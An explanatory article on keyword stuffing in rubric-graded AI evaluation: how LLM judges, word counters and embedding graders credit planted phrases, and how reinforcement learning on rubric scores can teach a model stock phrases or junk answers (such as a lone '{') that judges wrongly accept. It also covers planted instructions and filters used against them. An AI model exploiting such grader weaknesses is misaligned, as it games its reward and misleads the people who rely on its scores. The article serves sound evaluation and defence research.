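# Keyword stuffing in rubric-based grading of AI outputs, and the checks that detect it

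## Rubric grading and keyword stuffing: the basics

Many questions people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no single correct answer. For example, there is no answer key for advice to a worried relative. Evaluators therefore often score such answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do and faults it should avoid, each worth a number of points. Keyword stuffing is a way to get undeserved points by using the words and phrases that go with a good answer without the content they normally indicate.

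Each line of a rubric is a criterion, or item. Its weight is the number of points assigned to it, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The grader is the program or model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion. It can be a few lines of code that count words, but for open-ended questions it is more often an LLM judge, a second large language model that reads the question, the answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call LLM judges the default approach to evaluating generated text at scale.

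Rubrics came to AI from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three levels of detail from that field. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, an analytic rubric produces separate marks for separate qualities, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into small propositions that are either true of the answer or not. These yes-or-no criteria make a score easy to audit, but they also force the grader to mark a half-met criterion as either met or unmet. A stuffed answer gets most of its points from half-met criteria that the grader marks as met.

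HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is an example of large-scale rubric grading. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, part of a UK government library of AI evaluations, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and more than 48,000 criteria in total. The judge model grades one criterion at a time, so a single conversation can take 10 to 20 calls.

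Rubric scores also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that it produces more of whatever scored well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this method from tasks with a checkable answer to tasks with a rubric, treating a checkable answer as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Unnoticed keyword stuffing inflates benchmark scores, and when it is rewarded in training, the model learns to do it.

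### The name, and a rule that counts words

The term "keyword stuffing" comes from web search, where Google defines it as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate rankings. In a 2018 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, John Mueller of Google recalled that the practice "was popular in the 90's".

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, carry the idea over to model answers with a deliberately silly example. The instruction asks for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times, and the grader is a program that counts the word. An answer that begins "The food was delicious" and then repeats the adjective dozens of times passes. So does their example of a good review, which mentions delicious soup, noodles, dumplings, desserts and drinks. The program cannot tell them apart,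 because the count does not depend on what the surrounding words mean, or on whether there are any. (The good review in fact runs to two sentences, so a program that also enforced the length limit would reject it.)

Zhou and colleagues use the example to argue for LLM judges with several criteria, because a criterion for coherence or informativeness would catch the spam. They are surely right about spam this crude, but it is harder to catch an answer that is coherent, polite and on topic yet says nothing of substance.

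### A worked case

The following case is invented, as are its rubric and its answers. A woman writes that her father takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, that he has started ibuprofen for back pain, and that he now has dark stools. She asks what to do. The model replies:

> Drug interactions, signs of bleeding, knowing when to seek urgent care and consulting a professional all matter.

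To turn verdicts on this reply into a score, take the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use as a training reward. Add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, then divide by the sum of all the absolute weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

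Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. For a negative criterion, $g_k = 1$ means the fault is present, so the formula counts $1-g_k$. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The table gives the points each line contributes. The absolute weights sum to 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 20.

| Criterion | Weight | Stuffed answer, lenient grader | Stuffed answer, strict grader | Empty answer |
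|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the dark stools as a possible bleed | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises urgent care today | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises seeing a professional | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| States that he may continue the ibuprofen | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| R | | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The lenient grader matches a phrase in the reply to every positive criterion, such as "drug interactions" for the first and "signs of bleeding" for the second, and awards 15 points. The reply never tells the father to carry on with ibuprofen, so it also earns the 5 points on the rubric's last line, for a total of 20/20.

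A strict grader asks whether the reply makes the claim or gives the advice in the criterion. The reply names neither drug and does not say that the pair is dangerous. It lists signs of bleeding as a topic but never connects them to the dark stools. "Knowing when to seek urgent care" doesn't tell the daughter whether to seek it now, which is what she was asking. The reply still earns 2 points for the advice to see a professional, because that criterion requires so little that a bare mention more or less satisfies it. With the 5 points for avoiding the fault, the total is 7/20. An even stricter grader could withhold the 2 points as well, because the reply never quite tells this family to see anyone.

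The empty answer scores 5/20 because the last line of the rubric gives 5 points for not approving the ibuprofen. Any harmless answer to this question therefore scores at least 0.25. An answer can score 0 only if it meets none of the positive criteria and also approves the ibuprofen. Subtracting the 0.25 leaves the stuffed answer with 0.10 for its content from the strict grader and 0.75 from the lenient grader.

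Both the lenient and the strict grader have parallels in published work. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the mistakes LLM judges made when they credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In about a fifth of these cases, the judge had checked "only broad topic relevance rather than the precise claim", as the lenient grader does. The strict grader resembles the judge prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026), which tells the judge to score concepts rather than exact terms, and to give no credit for a concept if it has to fill in gaps. A prompt in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) similarly asks for a "no" when the answer only partially addresses a criterion. These prompts show what their designers want from a judge, but they are not evidence that the judge complies.

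### Other ways to compute the score

How much credit an answer gets for saying nothing depends partly on the scoring formula. HealthBench subtracts points when a fault is present, instead of adding them when it is absent, and divides by the positive points only. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that HealthBench's weights run from −10 to 10, that a single conversation can score below zero, and that the benchmark score is the average over conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1. Under this formula, the lenient grader in the warfarin case would still award 15/15 = 1.0, but the strict grader would award 2/15, or about 0.13, and the empty answer would get 0.

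For any one rubric, the two scales carry the same information. If $P$ is the sum of the positive weights, $N$ the sum of the absolute negative weights and $S$ the HealthBench-style score before any cut-off, then $R = (PS + N)/(P + N)$. Both scores therefore rank the answers to a given question in the same order. But a bad answer looks better under $R$, since 0.35 could pass for a mediocre effort in a way that 0.13 could not. In the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so $N$ was 0 and the two scores were the same.

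The wording of criteria also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench rubric for a user who vomits after every attempt to eat, with seven positive criteria worth 45 points in total. One model's answer gained 19 points and lost 6 for recommending emergency services inappropriately, so it scored 13/45, or 0.29. One positive criterion, worth 5 points, requires only that the answer contain no incorrect information, so an empty answer meets it if it is read literally. However, an empty answer would also lose 8 points under the same rubric for failing to hedge about the possible causes. A criterion is absence-based if an answer meets it by avoiding a fault, and presence-based if an answer meets it by containing something. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight.

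### Templates and case facts

The stuffed answer contains nothing specific to the father. The same sentence could be used for a question about aspirin before surgery or, with "bleeding" changed to "dehydration", for one about a child with a stomach bug. This kind of text is called a template, which is prepared text that a model reuses across prompts, changing only a few topic words. A template check measures how much of an answer matches text that would fit many prompts.

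A content-grounding check starts with the case facts, the particulars of the prompt that a good answer has to take into account. In this example, they are the warfarin, the recently started ibuprofen and the dark stools. The check tests whether the answer uses these facts or only repeats them. Suppose the model had opened with "Since your father takes warfarin, has started ibuprofen and now has dark stools, it is important to consider drug interactions". That sentence includes every case fact but draws no conclusion from any of them. Under one of the grading criteria in *PReMISE* (2026), an answer gets no credit for "echoing the prompt's jargon without demonstrating understanding".

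The two checks can disagree. Some fixed text is good advice wherever it appears, such as an instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain, and a model can also write a new but empty paragraph for every prompt. A template match is therefore a reason to suspect keyword stuffing, but it doesn't prove it.

### Full coverage and long answers

An honest answer to the daughter would use much of the same vocabulary:

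> Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises his risk of bleeding, and dark stools can mean he is already bleeding internally. He should not take any more ibuprofen, and a doctor needs to see him today, at an emergency department if necessary.

It scores 20/20 with either grader. The rubric's writers hoped for answers that cover every item, and it isn't suspicious for a model to have learned which points physicians expect. The lenient grader fails by giving this answer the same mark as the stuffed one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tries to separate the two with finer grades. It instructs the judge to distinguish superficial mention of a point from partial, adequate, strong and near-ideal treatment. The stuffed answer would be graded as superficial mention on three of the four positive criteria.

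Verbosity is a separate fault. If the honest answer went on for another page about posture, mattresses and the history of warfarin, it would be worse because the urgent part would be harder to find, but it would still deserve its 20 points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rates coverage of the rubric and necessity on separate scales of 1 to 7. The top mark for necessity requires that removing any part would noticeably weaken the answer. The padded answer should score high on coverage and low on necessity. With a strict rater, the stuffed answer should score low on coverage, even though it is only one sentence.

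The two faults are easy to confuse because long answers tend to score higher, if only because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, corrects for this with a formula introduced for a later version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional. The adjusted score is $s - c(\ell - 2000)$, where $s$ is the raw score, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original. On that subset, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.21. The raw scores, calculated back from those lengths, were roughly 42 and 39, so the correction reverses the models' order.

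Scoring length with an explicit formula has some advantage over asking the judge to assess it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot replies in a synthetic test set of 100 conversations. It correctly identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

A length correction doesn't counter keyword stuffing, and it can raise a stuffed answer's score. The stuffed warfarin answer is only 112 characters long, so the HealthBench Hard formula would add about 0.15 for brevity, raising even the strict grader's score from 0.13 to 0.28.

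## How graders respond when keywords are planted in poor answers

The two graders in the warfarin case were hypothetical. Researchers have tested real graders by planting expected words or phrases in texts that don't deserve extra credit and checking whether the marks go up. The texts have included exam essays, search results and financial advertisements. The graders have included programs that match words, programs that compare numerical summaries of meaning, and LLM judges.

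### Word matching

A word-matching grader works like the program that counted "delicious" in restaurant reviews, but it usually checks for a list of terms. For the warfarin question, the list might contain "interaction", "bleeding" and "urgent care", and the stuffed answer contains all three. Planted words raise the score because the grader measures only words. It would also give no credit to "Take him to hospital tonight", which matches nothing on the list but is better advice than anything in the stuffed answer.

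Exam boards had a version of this problem well before LLM judges existed. Automated essay-scoring engines measure more than word count, but a student can raise some of what they measure in the same way. Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued in *Managing What We Can Measure* that as states came to rely on automated scoring, it was critical to investigate how easily students could game it. Both worked at the time for Educational Testing Service, the US organisation behind the GRE exam, and both are inventors on a patent that sets out a method for doing this, *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019).

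The method is to score a set of student answers, alter every answer in the same way, and score them again. The average difference is the score lift:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the $N$ original answers and $s(R_i)$ is the same answer after the alteration. One alteration added 15 or 30 words from the exam question. These words are on topic but add nothing to the essay. Higgins and colleagues ran the test on three scoring engines and ten exam questions, and all three engines gave higher average marks to the answers with the added words.

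They also tried repeating the whole essay once or twice and adding up to 30 "academic" words. Three settings for repetition, three for question words and six for academic words gave 54 versions of each essay, including the original. For each question and engine, they reported the combination that raised marks the most. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised the most vulnerable engine's average mark by more than a point. Adding two extra copies of the essay and nothing else gained only 0.18 points on that engine.

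The best result from so many combinations overstates what one student could expect from one guess. It better indicates what a model might gain in training, where the model can try many variations and keep those that score well.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A grader can compare an answer's vector with that of a reference answer, or with those of good and bad examples. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can match a paraphrase to the reference answer even when they share no words.

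The weakness is that a single vector represents the whole text, and its direction depends on the topic as well as the claims. The stuffed warfarin answer and the honest one are both about drugs, bleeding and urgent care, so their vectors could well be close together.

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes work by Baldwin and colleagues, who got a similarity-based grader of short medical answers to give credit for words picked at random from the question, medical terms picked at random, and keywords that an expert had picked from the question. The random words are the most worrying, because a candidate needs no medical knowledge to supply them. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which another grader could accept "nswvtnvakgxpm", a meaningless string with no keywords, as a correct answer.

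Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, built an embedding grader that uses several examples of good and bad text for each aspect of a standard. A text's score for one aspect is

$$\rho = \sigma(\bar{g} - \bar{b})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the text's average cosine with the good examples, $\bar{b}$ is its average cosine with the bad ones, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A text equally close to both sets scores 0.5.

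Sarkar averaged over the examples instead of taking the closest match, to limit how much a chance match with one example can raise the score. But averaging also limits how much real differences can change the score. With MiniLM, one of three embedding models in the test, the scores for unaltered texts all fell between 0.476 and 0.522. Inverting $\sigma$ shows that the average similarity to good examples differed from the average similarity to bad ones by at most about 0.1.

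### LLM judges of search results

An LLM judge reads the criterion and the answer as connected text, so it can detect things that the other graders tend to miss, such as a "not", a contradiction, or a topic that the answer mentions and then drops. Planted phrases can still mislead it, because in ordinary text the expected words are decent evidence of the expected content. For example, most web pages that contain every word of a search query are related to it.

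Search researchers tested the effect of planted keywords early, because they had begun to use LLMs to decide which passages answer which queries. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. These models are now well out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current judges, but later work builds on the study's design.

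Alaofi and colleagues made a nonsense passage for each of 53 queries by inserting the query at a random point among 100 randomly chosen English words. The models rated passages from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer), so every nonsense passage should have scored 0. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of them.

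GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes when the query's words were scattered through the nonsense, so it was doing more than counting words. It also did better with prompts that asked for an explanation or a judgement of how useful the passage would be. GPT-4o did much better than most other models, particularly on the nonsense passages.

They also planted queries in real passages that both the model and human assessors had rated irrelevant. GPT-4 gave more of these a mark above 0, but usually only a 1, which means that the passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. That arguably describes a passage with the query in the middle of it, so these errors are less serious than giving nonsense a 3.

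The usual comparison with human assessors would not have exposed the problem, because GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as human assessors agree with one another. With the simplest prompt, however, it labeled 53% of passages relevant, compared with 33% for the humans, and only 56% of its "relevant" labels were correct. Across all combinations of model and prompt, better agreement with humans was associated with fewer mistakes on the planted queries, but the correlation was only −0.68.

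Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, brought the experiment up to date with two newer but fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They planted queries in real passages and measured how often the model overrated a passage compared with human assessors. With the query in English, the rate rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3. (The paper's text puts the starting rates at 19% and 23% instead, which would make both increases three points larger.)

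They repeated this with the query in seven other languages, including Arabic, Irish and Vietnamese. The rates were 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 36% for Qwen3. GPT-OSS did worst with Vietnamese. A Vietnamese phrase shares almost no words with an English query, so word matching can't account for the effect. The judge seems to have given credit for the phrase's meaning, even though the passage around it didn't answer the query.

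Planted instructions had different effects in the two experiments. Alaofi and colleagues began each nonsense passage with a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer, and all but one of the larger models still gave every passage a 0. Vo and colleagues used a different kind of instruction, which in English raised the overrating rate to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen3.

Planted instructions, however, were easier to filter out than planted queries. PromptArmor, a filter that uses an LLM to remove planted text before grading, brought the rates for instructions back to near normal, but it usually didn't treat a planted query as an attack. Vo and colleagues found that when told to look for queries, it removed nearly all the direct copies but missed some rephrased ones. Natural-looking but irrelevant text was even harder to filter out. With the filter in place, Qwen3 still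 overrated 35% of passages when this text was in English.

### Principle-Bench: three kinds of grader on the same texts

Sarkar tested all three kinds of grader on Principle-Bench, a benchmark of 168 synthetic promotions for cryptoassets. The graders judge each promotion against one of two standards from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. The rule COBS 4.5A.3R requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the Consumer Duty requires firms to "deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Neither standard reduces to a checklist, because a promotion can include every required disclaimer and still mislead people.

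Of the 168 promotions, 100 are unaltered, 30 are paraphrases that avoid the wording of the examples, 10 are borderline cases and 28 are keyword-stuffed. A model made each stuffed promotion by inserting at least three example phrases that point to the wrong verdict, without changing the substance. One of the phrases for the Consumer Duty was "Client can absorb a total loss".

The LLM judge was gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the standard, the promotion and the full list of example phrases, so the planted phrases were listed there as signs of a good promotion. The word-matching grader counted phrases from the same list.

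On the unaltered promotions, the LLM judge was the most accurate, scoring 0.96 on COBS and 0.74 on the Consumer Duty. The keyword counter scored 0.52 and 0.54, and all three embedding models scored 0.50 on both standards. On the stuffed promotions, the judge still scored 0.92 on COBS but dropped to 0.27 on the Consumer Duty, below the embedding models' 0.67.

Sarkar attributes the difference between the standards to the kind of phrase used. The COBS examples are general claims, such as "presents a fair picture", and a misleading promotion that makes such a claim about itself is still visibly misleading. The Consumer Duty examples are short factual statements that would count in the promotion's favour if true.

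Sarkar also tested a cascade, in which a cheap grader handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive grader. The keyword counter went first and passed a case to the LLM judge only if the counter's score fell between 0.4 and 0.6. On unaltered COBS promotions the cascade scored 0.94, close to the judge's 0.96. On stuffed ones it scored 0%, because the planted phrases put the counter's score outside that range, on the wrong side, and the judge was never called. The judge alone would have been right 92% of the time. The cascade also saved little, because it referred 89% of the unaltered promotions to the judge.

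The 0% result is mostly a consequence of the design, since the planted phrases came from the same list that the counter uses. Even so, the first grader in a cascade should not be one that the expected attack can easily fool, at least if it can pass an answer without a second check.

### How far to trust the Principle-Bench numbers

The headline drop in accuracy, from 0.74 to 0.27, depends on very few promotions. The reported accuracies are consistent with 15 stuffed promotions for the Consumer Duty and 13 for COBS. If those counts are right, the judge graded 4 of the 15 Consumer Duty promotions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.52.

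The drop is probably exaggerated as well, because 0.74 is the wrong starting point. The unaltered set appears to be half compliant and half non-compliant. A grader that called every promotion compliant would then have an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.67, exactly what the embedding models got. (F1 combines the share of "compliant" verdicts that are correct with the share of compliant promotions that the grader finds.) On the Consumer Duty, the LLM judge had an accuracy of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.80, which means it passed nearly all the compliant promotions and about half of the non-compliant ones, even without keyword stuffing.

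Sarkar describes the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions as non-compliant ones with compliance claims added. If so, the judge's accuracy on non-compliant promotions fell from about half to 4 out of 15 when the claims were added, and with so few cases that drop could easily be chance. Sarkar does say that the judge gave credit for the planted statements, so there is probably some effect, but 47 points is not a good estimate of it.

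The labels are another weak point. For each promotion, Sarkar told gpt-oss:120b which verdict the text should deserve, then used that verdict as the correct label. Sarkar fixed the scoring rubric in advance, but no outside annotator checked whether the promotions deserved their intended verdicts. The same model later judged the promotions it had written.

The embedding models scored 0.67 on the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions, which would be 10 out of 15. That is compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that the models resist keyword stuffing. If a grader can't tell good promotions from bad ones, it makes no reliable judgement that a planted phrase could change. A program that rejected every promotion would get a perfect score on this measure.

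To rule out a problem with the texts, Sarkar ran a second judge from a different model family, kimi-k2.6, and compared the two judges' verdicts. On the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions, their Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 1 means two graders always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. Sarkar concludes from this that the fault lies in the model, not the texts.

A low kappa shows that the verdicts depend on which judge is used, but not why. kimi-k2.6 may have graded correctly despite the planted phrases, or it may have made different mistakes. The judges would also disagree if the promotions were ambiguous, which would be a fault in the texts. They already disagreed a good deal on the unaltered Consumer Duty promotions, where kappa was 0.49, compared with 0.85 on COBS. The second judge's accuracy on the stuffed promotions would help settle the question, but the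 paper reports only its agreement with the first.

Finally, some of the planted phrases are arguably not keyword stuffing. "Client can absorb a total loss" is a factual claim, and in these promotions it is false. A grader that sees only the text can't check the client's finances. It might notice that the writer of a public advertisement couldn't know this about the client, or that the rest of the promotion suggests otherwise. Without such clues, stricter reading won't reveal that the claim is false. By contrast, a careful reader can see from the text alone that the stuffed warfarin answer gives no advice.

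### Reversing the answer or the criterion

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers that graders had already scored and checked whether the scores fell. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others at random, or added irrelevant ones. They ran the tests on HealthBench and WildBench, another popular rubric-based benchmark.

Reversal had the clearest effect. Scores fell as more sentences were reversed, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score per unit share of sentences, then reversing half of a HealthBench answer lowers its score by about 0.19. This is good evidence that LLM judges don't merely match words. A keyword counter would treat "He should stop taking ibuprofen" and "he should not stop taking ibuprofen" alike, because they use nearly the same words.

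Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. *RubricRobustness* describes this to general readers as a blind spot, because the graders often failed to penalise filler. That is true if the rubric is supposed to measure overall quality, but most rubric items test whether an answer makes a certain point, and the filler left the original points in place. The result is therefore more relevant to verbosity than to keyword stuffing.

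*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reverses the criterion and leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had a third model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that paid attention to the criterion should often change its verdict, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with LLaMA's. This seems hard to reconcile with the sensitivity to reversed answers, and it suggests that the judge may have responded more to an answer's general quality or topic than to the criterion's precise wording.

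The figures may overstate the fault, however. Suppose the criterion "advises urgent care" becomes "advises against urgent care". The stuffed warfarin answer does neither, so a strict judge should return "not met" both times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* counts any unchanged verdict as a failure to respond to the change, so it would count these two correct verdicts against the judge. How much that matters depends on how many answers don't address the criterion.

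### Judges with a model answer to hand

Some evaluators give the judge a reference answer as well as a rubric. This can help the judge recognise a correct answer, but a poor answer could also gain credit by resembling the reference.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short answers to science questions, with a rubric and a reference answer in the prompt. When they replaced the students' answers with fixed strings such as "Solution" or "I don't know", demands for a good mark, or text imitating the grader's output format, the model rejected more than 90% of each kind.

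That result is reassuring, but "I don't know" is an easy test for keyword stuffing because it contains no keywords. The judge did less well on irrelevant answers from real students, which it often marked as partially correct on a five-way scale. In general, it was more lenient than the human graders. When it accepted an empty answer, one cause was that it reconstructed the correct reasoning from the reference answer and credited the student with it. A stuffed answer would invite the same mistake, because each keyword points the judge to something it can fill in.

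Deng and colleagues also found that replacing words in the student answers with synonyms lowered the judge's accuracy more than typos or paraphrasing did. The judge may favour the expected wording. If so, the bias that rewards planted keywords would also penalise answers that use other words. But the researchers point out that some automatic substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark was fair for those answers.

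In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the worse answer in each of 1,056 pairs to resemble the rubric or the reference without changing its content. Six judges then scored both answers in each pair.

The judges picked the better answer 2 to 7 percentage points less often when the rewriting drew on the rubric, and 9 to 16 points less often when it drew on the reference answer. The judges could see the rubric or reference, and for those who saw the reference, the drop was larger than the benefit of having it.

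Resemblance to the reference only partly explains this result, because judges that never saw the reference also lost 6 to 11 points on the answers rewritten to resemble it. The rewritten answers must therefore have looked better in their own right, and some may have been better. Li and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve the meaning, but it may not have done so, since it is hard to make a poor answer resemble an excellent one without adding some of what makes the excellent one good.

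Including the rubric reduced accuracy most for two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before giving a verdict. On the rewritten answers, both were about 2 points less accurate with the rubric than without it, while the difference for the other four judges was less than 1 point. More reasoning is therefore not a reliable defence, although none of these models is recent.

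### What counted as being fooled

The results vary so much partly because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Grader | What the researchers planted or changed | In what | What counted as being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Exam-scoring engines | Words from the question, academic words, repetition | Ordinary student answers | A higher average mark |
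| Alaofi and colleagues | Nine LLMs | The search query, whole or in scattered words | Nonsense and irrelevant passages | Any mark above 0 |
| Vo and colleagues | Two LLMs | The query in eight languages, instructions, irrelevant text | Real search results | Overrating more passages than before |
| Sarkar | All three kinds | Example phrases for the wrong verdict | Synthetic promotions | A wrong verdict |
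| Sharma and colleagues | Benchmark judges | Reversed, deleted or irrelevant sentences | Answers already scored | Too small a fall in the score |
| Deng and colleagues | One LLM | A fixed string in place of the answer | Science questions | Failing to reject the string |
| Li and colleagues | Six LLMs | Resemblance to the rubric or reference | The worse of two answers | Picking out the better answer less often |

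The nonsense passages of Alaofi and colleagues give the cleanest test, because they clearly deserved a 0. But they are unlike anything a chatbot would write. The poor answers in *Curse of Knowledge* are much more realistic, which makes it harder to be sure that they deserved no extra credit. Avoiding this trade-off probably requires careful human grading of the altered texts.

The figures also start from different baselines. GPT-4's 26% is the share of worthless passages that got the top mark. Qwen3's 38% is a rate of overrating that was already 26% without the planted query, so planting it added only 12 points. The experiments don't support comparing the two figures directly, which would make Qwen3 look worse than GPT-4.

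The closest match to the stuffed warfarin answer is Sarkar's set, in which the planted phrases come from the grader's own list of what to look for. But those phrases were added to a promotion that already had its own purpose and content, while the warfarin answer contains nothing else. This could make the warfarin answer easier to catch, because it has no real content to make the phrases credible. It could also be harder to catch, because a fluent sentence made entirely of expected phrases doesn't stand out the way a query planted in a page of nonsense does.

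## How training on rubric scores rewards unearned credit

Researchers chose and planted the phrases in the experiments described so far, but a model can find such phrases by itself during reinforcement learning. If the grader gives credit for a phrase alone, the model can end up using it everywhere without anyone intending it.

### The training loop

Mahmoud and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in this study), and the grader scores each answer against the rubric. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and answers scoring below it become less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation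 of the group's scores.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the daughter's question about warfarin: the honest answer, the stuffed answer, "Take him to hospital tonight", and a few kind words with no advice. With the reward $R$ from the worked case, the two graders would produce these advantages:

| Answer | R, lenient grader | Advantage | R, strict grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
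| Honest answer | 1.0 | +0.82 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Stuffed answer | 1.0 | +0.82 | 0.35 | −0.56 |
| "Take him to hospital tonight" | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.55 | +0.04 |
| Kind words only | 0.25 | −1.22 | 0.25 | −0.86 |

Training on the lenient grader's scores makes the model more likely to give the stuffed answer, just as strongly as the honest one, and less likely to give the advice to go to hospital. Training on the strict grader's scores makes the stuffed answer less likely and leaves the likelihood of the hospital advice roughly unchanged.

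Stock phrases also get more chances to earn a reward. The fact that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin earns points on very few questions, but "consulting a professional" could earn them on thousands. Random grading mistakes would mostly cancel out over that many answers, but mistakes that always favour the same phrase don't.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small gain in score into a large advantage. If seven of eight answers score 0.25 and the eighth scores 0.35 because it adds one stock phrase, the eighth answer's advantage is about 2.5, the same as if it had scored 1.0. So when a model's answers to a question are otherwise equally poor, training can reinforce a phrase worth 2 points out of 20 as strongly as a perfect answer.

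### Which weaknesses a model finds

A phrase can spread only if the model sometimes writes it and the grader sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply these two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, $p$ is the share of those answers that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, or how often the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. In their runs $N$ was 256, so a pattern that made up 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepted 60% of the time would receive about six undeserved rewards per step.

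Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with an LLM judge that compared each answer with a reference answer rather than a rubric. The patterns were 14 kinds of junk, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer was correct. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, originally produced junk in only 19 of 174,760 answers. To raise that rate, they first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk. Each kind of junk made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

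Junk took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, meaning that wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. In all 12, the kind with the highest exposure took hold first. The kind that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6, and the kind that the model wrote most often came first in only 2.

Six more tests each used two kinds of junk, which together made up no more than 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In each pair, the model wrote one kind more often and the judge accepted the other more readily. The kind the model wrote more often took hold first in all six tests, but in three of them, the kind the judge accepted more readily had replaced it by the end of training.

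A judge that grades ordinary answers accurately can still reward junk during training. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was a more accurate judge than the model it was built from, at 0.979 against 0.933. But on hard problems, training with it led to persistent junk answers in all three runs, compared with one of three runs with the original model as judge. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. GPT-4 had a similar weakness when judging search results, despite agreeing well with human assessors.

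Junk spread only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, most answers in a group deserve their reward, so an undeserved reward is not far above the group's average. An undeserved reward on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. This suggests that in rubric training, stock phrases will spread fastest on questions the model rarely answers well.

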